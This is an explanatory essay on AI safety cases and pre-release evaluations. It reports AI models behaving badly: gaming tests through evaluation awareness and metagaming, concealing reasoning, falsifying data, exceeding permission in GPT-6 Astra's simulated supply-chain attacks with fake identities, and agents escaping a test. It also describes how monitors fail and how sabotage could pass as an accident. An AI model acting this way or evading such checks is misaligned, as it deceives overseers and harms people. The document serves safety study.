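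SaferAI's researchers would like to check the step-by-step estimates against overall ones, but they have lacked the time and the money to pay experts. The comparison would be worth the cost. If the experts directly estimated 40 successful attacks a year in the ransomware example and multiplying the step-by-step estimates gave 8, the evaluators would know that something outside the five steps mattered more than anything they had tested, and they could ask the experts what it was.

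## Safety cases: arguing from test results to a claim of safety

Testing gives a developer success rates, benchmark scores and perhaps a rough estimate of expected harm. These results don't establish on their own that the model is safe to release. A safety case is the written argument from the results to that conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

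A list of scores leaves this work to the reader. Suppose the developer in the ransomware example reports that its model solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, refused 97 per cent of harmful requests and raised the volunteers' success rate by 15 percentage points. A reader can't tell which figure mattered for the release, or what score would have stopped it. In a safety case, the developer has to state both.

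### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims Argument Evidence (CAE) is a common format for safety cases. Claims are the statements that the author wants readers to accept. Evidence consists of test results and other facts. Arguments are the reasoning that leads from the evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one.

For the ransomware model, the top claim might be that selling access through the developer's own servers will lead to fewer than five extra successful attacks in the next year. With the invented figures used earlier, in which 2.7 of 200 yearly attempts succeed, this holds if two smaller claims are true. The first is that the model raises the groups' chance of getting past a firm's defences from 10 per cent to no more than 28 per cent. The second is that it changes neither the number of attempts nor the chances at the other steps. The trial with volunteers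 is evidence for the first claim, provided the author can argue that the practice network resembles a real firm's. No trial supports the claim about the number of attempts, and a list of scores would not reveal this gap because it would include only the trials that were run.

A defeater is a doubt or counter-example that would undermine a step in the case. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as when police records reveal that attempts doubled after the release of a similar model. Others remove the evidence for a claim without showing that it is false. If the monitoring software on the practice network was switched off during the trial, the claim about defences may still be true, but the developer no longer has evidence for it.

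Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, makes the search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) part of writing the case. The author either answers each defeater or records it as a residual doubt, with an estimate of the risk and a reason for accepting it. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, an argument in the same format for the opposite conclusion, which helps counter the habit of looking only for support.

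### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit safety cases for an AI model so far, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind made an inability argument, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it was misaligned. The company did not try to prove that the model had no unintended aims.

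The case has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Its stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, would have to match that of the most skilled humans. Its situational awareness would have to be at least basic, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings, using them to get things done and seeking out more. The second branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

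The tests belong to the second branch, and five of them concerned stealth. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, delete or alter the traces, and escape later detection. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor would miss it. A third was a long strategic task that involved breaking rules, and the other two dealt with patterns of oversight and with sabotaging people's decisions. DeepMind compared the model's results with those of a few people.

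Eleven more tests concerned situational awareness. In nine, the model could finish its task only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file. In the other two, it had to repair a broken tool or find information in logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both sets. DeepMind expected the safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months.

The estimated risk depends heavily on the claim that harm requires both abilities. Suppose that, after testing, there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has the stealth and a 20 per cent chance that it has the awareness, and that the two are independent. The chance that the model could cause harm is 1 per cent if harm requires both, but 24 per cent if either is enough. Better tests of the model would not show whether harm requires both.

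*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) gives examples of how a model might cause harm with only one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. A stealthy model without situational awareness might find what it needs in the instructions and documents that staff give it. A model with situational awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers advised DeepMind to claim that the model lacks both abilities. This would have been a small change, since the model had failed both sets of tests.

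### What six reviewers found in three months

Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They first read the case separately and noted their doubts, so that they would not adopt each other's. Then they took the role of opponents and tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. Bloomfield, one of the six, had helped write both Assurance 2.0 and the CAE guidance, so some of the complaints about format come from comparing DeepMind's work with a reviewer's own method, but the more important findings do not depend on the format.

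DeepMind never defined "severe harm" in the case. In a separate document, it had said that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The definition matters because DeepMind's argument relies on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. That claim has no known counter-example if severe harm means human extinction, but it is hard to defend if losing a billion dollars counts.

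It was also unclear which system the case covered. The reviewers outlined the kind of system a company would use in practice, with 11 components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the software that coordinates them, the monitors and the people in charge. DeepMind tested only the language model. But memory can give a model facts about its surroundings that it failed to work out in a test, and coordinating software can combine steps that look harmless individually into a harmful sequence. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

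The four-month limit had no measurable condition, such as a score at which the case would lapse. This is awkward for an inability argument, which relies on the model lacking many abilities that the developer is trying to build. Planning ability, for example, makes a model a better product but also better at deception.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards of a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had meant it as research. If it was research, several of their complaints are unfair, since few research papers include a hazard log and numerical risk targets. But DeepMind also cited the paper in its public document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro, where readers would naturally take it as a reason to think the model safe.

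| Claim in DeepMind's case | Support that DeepMind gave | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness | Expert consensus, with two works cited | The works show that awareness matters for safety, but not how much of it harm requires |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people | A plausible analogy without worked examples |
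| The model lacks that stealth | Five tests and a human comparison | Moderate support for weakness on the tests, weak support for weakness in use |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Eleven tests | Moderate support for weakness on the tests, weak support for weakness in use |

The reviewers judged each result by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The test of covering tracks did well by this standard, because a model with excellent stealth should have succeeded. The test on sabotaging decisions did poorly. Models swayed people's choices undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Success in this test may also depend more on persuasion than on stealth. The reviewers thought the 11 situational awareness tests amounted to about three distinct ones.

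They also argued that behavioural tests alone can never be enough for a system that could cause severe harm. In other industries, they wrote, such systems typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure is rarer than one in n takes about 3n independent trials without a failure, or three billion trials in this case. The reviewers gave no unit for the probability, such as an hour of use, and the standard seems too strict for a few months of supervised use inside a company. But even showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 realistic, independent trials, and repeating the same 16 tests would not supply them. The reviewers therefore also wanted other kinds of evidence, including how the company controls changes to its models and who has the authority to stop a deployment.

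### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

The reviewers concluded that severe harm does not require top human-level stealth. Their best-known counter-examples are two software accidents. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, people under ordinary oversight did the damage without hiding anything.

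Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike clearly meets it. Both examples are also open to the objection that nobody at these firms was trying to cause harm. Companies approve thousands of harmless changes for every disaster, and a saboteur cannot rely on chance. The accidents show that a single approved change can do severe damage, but not that someone who wanted the damage could have arranged it.

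DeepMind's claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm does not mention intent, which helps the reviewers here. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made this top-level claim broad on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. An accident under ordinary oversight is therefore a fair counterexample.

Accidents are also evidence about how sabotage could succeed. A code reviewer sees the code but not the author's motive, so if honest mistakes of a certain kind get through, a saboteur can make the same mistake on purpose and pass it off as an accident. The saboteur has to know which mistakes get through and have enough self-control to leave no record of the plan, but probably doesn't need exceptional stealth. A saboteur who has to succeed repeatedly, or keep working after the damage is discovered, would need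 to be far stealthier.

The reviewers briefly mention a closer case, Société Générale, in an appendix. In 2008, the French bank discovered that one of its traders had concealed unauthorised bets, which cost it about €4.9 billion. He deliberately deceived his overseers, although he was hoping for a profit. DeepMind could reply that he was one of the unusually skilled people its argument allows for, and neither side can settle this without a definition of "top human-level".

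The counter-examples therefore refute DeepMind's claim about oversight as worded and weaken the case for such a high stealth threshold. They are little evidence of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which was poor at concealing its actions, could have carried out a sabotage. The reviewers' scenarios of human error are more relevant to AI. In one, a researcher tests a model in a sandbox with too much access to other systems, and the model uses that access to establish itself outside the company. The model needs to be good at hacking and planning, while stealth and situational awareness are helpful but unnecessary. Three months after the review appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Those were newer models from a different company, but the incident makes the scenario harder to dismiss.

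DeepMind clarified its top-level claim for the reviewers before they began. It also had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but the published version does not include a rebuttal. In its own paper, DeepMind had already pointed out 10 of the 20 defeaters that the reviewers list, including that an AI can act faster than people can follow and that a company might watch it less closely to save money. DeepMind thought that its case would hold in the near future anyway, but it did not estimate the remaining risk from these defeaters or explain why that risk was acceptable. Assurance 2.0 requires both before anyone relies on a case with open defeaters.

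### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose as safety cases. METR published five reviews of them between October 2025 and November 2026, drawing on unpublished material from the company. The first review covered a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Bowman and colleagues judged the risk that Anthropic's models would, on their own initiative, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible.

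Anthropic considered nine routes to such a catastrophe, including hidden weaknesses in software, corrupted training data for later models and a model that copies itself out of the company. Three general claims supported the conclusion for Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. The third claim is about the model's propensities, so Anthropic's argument, unlike DeepMind's, did not rely on inability alone.

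METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. It fully accepted the claim about complex tasks and "mostly" agreed with the other two, but raised three significant issues. First, a model might hide a bad aim without ever writing about it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer. If concealment had become a habit in training, monitors reading the chain of thought would find nothing. Second, METR thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test more easily than Anthropic allowed, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Third, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. METR noted that current models might be capable of such sabotage if the company took no precautions.

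METR did not think these issues changed the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much in pursuit of a hidden aim. This reasoning is sound, but it means the conclusion relied on the claim about complex tasks for much of the support that the other two claims were meant to provide. When a later model can work reliably for hours, the doubts about hidden aims will matter more, even if nobody has learned anything new about such aims.

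The reviewers' questions also changed the report. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to make its chain of thought look innocent. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. A reader who sees only the final documents will underestimate how much Anthropic and METR disagreed.

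Some of the minor issues concerned evidence that did not support the claim it was cited for. Anthropic had cited the fact that users could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions as a sign that the model was not capable of complicated schemes. METR replied that being easy to trick is almost no indication of how well a model handles complex tasks. Anthropic had also shown that its auditors could detect models deliberately trained to misbehave. METR pointed out that the misbehaviour in those trials was broad and easy to trigger, so the results were little evidence that auditors could detect rare or subtle kinds.

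In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found the evidence on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally clear but called for more analysis in places. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was much more critical. It found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development in any field. This does not mean that METR considered the risk high, but a company that wants to rely on such a claim would need a better argument for it.

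In its next report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. METR reviewed the misalignment section on 20 October and the section on automated research on 5 November. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, apparently about the first review, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

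At about that time, METR also reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic had some key findings removed from the public version. If she is right, Anthropic can no longer argue that its models are unable to speed up research this much.

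### When the model has the ability

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to change the top claim from "the model cannot do this" to "people who use the model in this setting, with these safeguards, will not use it to cause the harm". The developer must then produce evidence about the safeguards. DeepMind's case already relied partly on safeguards. DeepMind presented it as an inability argument, but the reviewers noticed that it depended on human oversight to set the stealth threshold. An argument that safeguards will contain a capable and possibly hostile model is usually called a control argument.

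For misuse, the most useful evidence comes from running the same test before and after adding the safeguards. Suppose that 10 per cent of volunteers get past the practice network's defences with web search alone, 40 per cent with the bare model, and 16 per cent with the protected product. The safeguards have cut the uplift from 30 percentage points to 6, a reduction of four-fifths. A test of the protected product alone would have given the same 16 per cent, but the developer would not have known whether the safeguards were working or the model would have given little help even without them. The difference matters if thieves copy the model, because they will get the bare version, with which 40 per cent of volunteers succeed.

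Volunteers may also give up sooner than criminals would, so the developer asks specialists to find a way around the safeguards and gives their method to new volunteers, 34 per cent of whom succeed. The yearly harm now depends on how long such a method circulates before the developer blocks it. With the earlier figures, the claim of fewer than five extra attacks a year holds as long as a working method is available for less than about eight months of the year. The developer can include this condition in the safety case and watch for a breach after release, which is easier than monitoring any part of an inability argument.

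A safety case that relies on a filter also needs records showing that the filter was running for every group of people with access to the model. Anthropic released its first models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August 2026 report that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The filters could have passed every laboratory test during those eleven months.

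Strong filters also block honest users. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that worrying results from uplift trials had led the company to adopt very strict biological filters. Few dangerous requests get through, but the filters stop so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use the restrictions as a selling point. This creates commercial pressure to loosen the filters, the kind of economic defeater DeepMind listed. A safety case should state how strict the filters must stay for the claim to hold, since the people who later adjust them may not have written the case.

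For a model that might act against its developer, the main safeguard is often monitoring, which can be tested by measuring how much sabotage the monitors catch. In its first review, METR recommended that Anthropic try its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave. People can also play the attacker, as one METR researcher did when he or she spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026. METR announced a similar exercise at OpenAI that October, carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new weaknesses, so neither company could have assumed in a safety case that its monitors would catch everything. These weaknesses do not show that the monitoring was poor, because a determined attacker with inside access nearly always finds something.

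How staff respond to an alarm matters as much as how often monitors detect sabotage. If monitors catch 90 per cent of sabotage attempts and staff shut the model down after the first one caught, the model has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before it is shut down. If staff ignore the alarms and the model tries 20 times, it has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A control argument therefore needs evidence about people as well as software, such as results from drills that measure how quickly someone with the authority to stop the model does so.

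These arguments are hardest to make during training, when the model is still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training runs continue.

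This is a sensible extension. Barrett and colleagues had already treated reinforcement learning as a period with its own risks, because a model may learn from its rewards to protect itself or acquire resources. They wanted DeepMind to either exclude this period from its safety case or argue that it was safe.

But a safety case for the next stage of training concerns a model that does not exist yet. As with tests for warning signs, the model may change a great deal before the next test, so the case has to state how much more capable it could become before the developer's containment might fail. If the next test shows a larger gain than that, training has to stop until somebody has written a new case.

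## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

A safety case for a release relies on an inference from how a model behaved in tests to how it will behave in use. This inference is easier to make for abilities than for propensities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test of ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). With their safeguards disabled, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI noted that the network had no security staff, real users or cloud services, and that a configuration mistake had given the models an easier start than it intended. A real company might therefore stop the same attack. The models clearly have the skills they used, but it is still uncertain how much harder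 a real network would be.

To evaluate a propensity, evaluators need a representative sample of the situations the model will meet, as Sharkey and colleagues argued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

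### Coverage, representativeness and evaluation awareness

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why most tests poorly predict how often a model will misbehave after release. They work at OpenAI and studied its models.

One reason a model may behave differently in use than it did under test is that the test prompts left out some of the ways people use it. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour when it released the model.

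A test's prompts may cover every kind of use but in the wrong proportions. Suppose half the prompts in a test try to provoke the model, while only one in 1,000 real conversations does. Model A fails on 20 per cent of the provocations and 0.1 per cent of ordinary prompts. Model B fails on 10 per cent and 0.3 per cent. In the test, A fails about 10 per cent of the time and B about 5 per cent, so B looks twice as safe. In use, A fails in 0.12 per cent of conversations and B in 0.31 per cent. Evaluators who know how common each kind of prompt is in use can correct for this by weighting the results, but weighting can't correct for a kind of prompt that the test left out.

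OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave, suggested that GPT-5.4 would help with violent wrongdoing slightly more often than GPT-5.2 had. In real use, the rate fell by more than a third.

The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It identified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, and mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

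In two groups of tests for bad behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in 62 and 76 per cent of cases, compared with 0.12 per cent in real conversations. Researchers call this metagaming. A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one, but metagaming leaves evaluators unsure whether good behaviour in those tests would continue without a grader.

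### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues try to avoid all three problems by replaying past conversations. They pick messages at random from ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying details. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model then checks each reply for known kinds, and the share of replies that show each kind becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real replies to test the forecast.

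The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools, in about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models, so the forecasts do not cover those uses.

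The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
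| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers' forecast for tools was impressive because it almost exactly matched a tripling of the rate. Their forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21.

The method was best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 comparisons between the replays and the Challenging Prompts covered behaviours whose rate changed by at least half. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in 7.

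The evidence that it predicts the rates themselves is weaker. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of forecasts and observed rates. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and this alone produces a high correlation. In the figures published for GPT-5.4, the observed rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with the old model's rates. A developer who assumed that nothing would change would therefore have done nearly as well by this measure.

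Williams and colleagues compared their method with a forecast based on that assumption and could not show that their method was better overall. Their method was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half. This makes it more useful than the overall comparison suggests, because a developer mainly needs warning of changes.

They also compared their forecasts with estimates based on the Challenging Prompts and found an advantage that would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time (p = 0.047). They do not count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved the replay method after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes. The same comparison gave p = 0.13 with the forecasts they had registered before the release.

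To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay, not from a change in what people were asking. Most of the largest errors came from the replay. Without them, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its replay software but cannot control what its customers ask.

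The replays did much better than conventional tests on evaluation awareness. The researchers measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised a test, mentioned being in one in its reasoning, and engaged in metagaming. All three rates in the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

### Rare harms and agents that use tools

A replay can reveal only the failures that occur in the conversations it uses. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a case. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If they all had one conversation a week with this model, it would do something catastrophic about 70 times a week.

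Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failure is likely, then correcting the estimate for that selection. If all the catastrophic failures came from a group making up one in 1,000 conversations, and the developer could identify that group, a million replays from it would contain about 100 failures. But the developer has to know which conversations are likely to fail. The method also fails if the danger comes from a new tool, which nobody could have used in the old conversations.

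The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release. If the audit notices everything that appears at least ten times, this is evidence against any new kind that occurs more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. The researchers assumed that it does. Their main support is that the audit found the calculator trick when they ran it on replays for GPT-5.1.

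Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions have effects. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and what it does next depends on what comes back. The developer can't connect an unreleased model to live systems, since it might do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

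At first, when a third model had to pick the real version from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. If it could not tell them apart, it would have chosen the simulated one about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5 per cent.

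Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the method to replay 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

The replays were somewhat less convincing with Astra, and the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. OpenAI considers the judge's figure more informative because the original work came from several models. A replay that seemed real to one model may not seem real to a more capable one, so the developer has to measure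 realism again for each release.

### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulation

On 28 September 2026, three and a half weeks after Astra's release, AISI published a much less favourable result. Its test was based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software. Astra had to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other models simulated the internet, so no attack could reach a real system. AISI was testing whether Astra would stay within the exercise or carry out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on).

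Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 was given a smaller set of tests. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often sent a request for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

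AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the rates measure the model's behaviour without them. They show that, in the simulation, Astra can carry out these attacks and its training does not reliably prevent them. They also allow a fair comparison with Sol, which was tested under the same conditions.

To convert 29.2 per cent into a rate in real use, a developer would also need the share of real tasks that resemble the test and the share of attacks that the safeguards miss. If these were one in 10,000 and 5 per cent, Astra would complete about 1.5 attacks per million tasks, or 15 in a month with 10 million tasks. Both inputs are invented, and an error in either would change the result in proportion.

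The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. In results that AISI gave OpenAI before the release, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These counts should not be combined with the later 29.2 per cent. A developer could reduce the danger considerably by writing clearer instructions, but its customers will not always write them.

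OpenAI had tested for nearly the same fault and ranked the two models in the opposite order. It took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. In the other test, which also simulated a frustrated hacking agent, Astra looked nearly five times worse than Sol.

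Both results could be accurate. Astra may have learned to leave nearby systems alone but not strangers' software on the internet, or it may have recognised one of the tests. Either way, neither percentage measures a general tendency to break rules, and a developer who had run only one test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other situation.

AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be harmed, the test is weak evidence about what it would do on the real internet. However, a model that believes its surroundings are simulated could still harm real people, because it may be wrong. Models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then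 gone beyond their permitted scope. In an AISI exercise of 122 runs with seven models, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### When two theories predict the same result

A single test result can't settle some disagreements about a model, because people have different theories of what the result means. Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's planted-answer test is an example. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 20 per cent chance that Astra would break rules whenever it expected to get away with it, and both agree that a well-behaved model would pass the test.

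The first researcher believes that a rule-breaking model would usually break the rules during the test, and would pass only 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the perfect score lowers her estimate of the probability that the model is a rule-breaker from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. The second researcher believes that a model this capable would suspect that it was being tested, and would pass 95 per cent of the time even if it tended to break rules. His estimate falls only from 20 per cent to 19 per cent. If he also thought that an honest model would make occasional mistakes and pass only 60 per cent of the time, the perfect score would raise his estimate to 28 per cent.

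More results of the same kind would not settle their disagreement, since each can also explain the rest of OpenAI's evidence. The second researcher would point out that the biggest improvements came in tests resembling the Hugging Face breach, while serious flags in simulated office coding only halved. He would expect this if OpenAI had trained away the faults it knew about and left the underlying tendency in place. The first would reply that OpenAI says it built no training exercises to target the planted-answer test. She could add that Astra also improved on a test of unfamiliar workplace restrictions, which OpenAI wrote after training ended. Sol tried to get round the restrictions in 64 per cent of cases and Astra in 19 per cent.

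An evaluation might still settle such a dispute, but the researchers need a test for which their theories predict different results. They could give Astra several versions of the same task, from an obvious exercise to a close copy of real work. If Astra behaves well only when it suspects a test, it should misbehave more as the task becomes more realistic. If its good behaviour is general, realism should make little difference.

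OpenAI has done a rough check of this kind. When it excluded the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This counts somewhat against the second researcher's theory, but the check misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

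Both researchers also have to apply their doubts consistently. Anyone who dismisses AISI's 29.2 per cent because Astra suspected a simulation has the same reason to doubt good scores in other artificial tests. Apollo Research applied this standard to its own favourable result. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included references to being in an evaluation in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo also had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

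Testing cannot settle the dispute if the second researcher believes that Astra can recognise every test and will behave well in all of them, because no test result could then count against his theory. Weiss warned about this fault in loosely stated theories of social programmes. The researcher would have to say what other evidence might change his mind, such as a reliable reading of a model's intentions from its internal workings. Records of real use would help with misbehaviour that happens often, but much less with a model that waits for one valuable opportunity, because its record would be clean until then.

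## From a test result to a decision

Developers usually have to decide what to do with a model before anyone has settled what its test results mean. They can release it, restrict it, change it or hold it back. An evaluation designed to inform one of these choices may be of little use for another.

### What each route needs from a test

In its 2023 theories of change, Apollo Research describes several ways in which evaluations could reduce harm. Most directly, evaluators find that a model is dangerous, and the developer withholds it from the public or denies it access to risky tools. Developers who expect an audit may take more care beforehand. Researchers can use test results to learn whether a safety technique works, which gives them many attempts at making a model safe rather than a single attempt on a model already in use. A vivid demonstration may persuade legislators that a danger is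 real.

A delay alone prevents harm only while it lasts. In the earlier ransomware example, the model added $10.8 million of expected harm a year, so holding it back for three months would prevent about $2.7 million. Safeguards that removed four-fifths of the added harm would prevent about $8.6 million each year they worked. A delay therefore prevents the most harm if the developer uses it to build safeguards, or if likely victims use it to repair their defences.

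| Route | Who has to act | What they need from the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a release | Executives | A threshold and a consequence fixed before the test, and a result before the launch |
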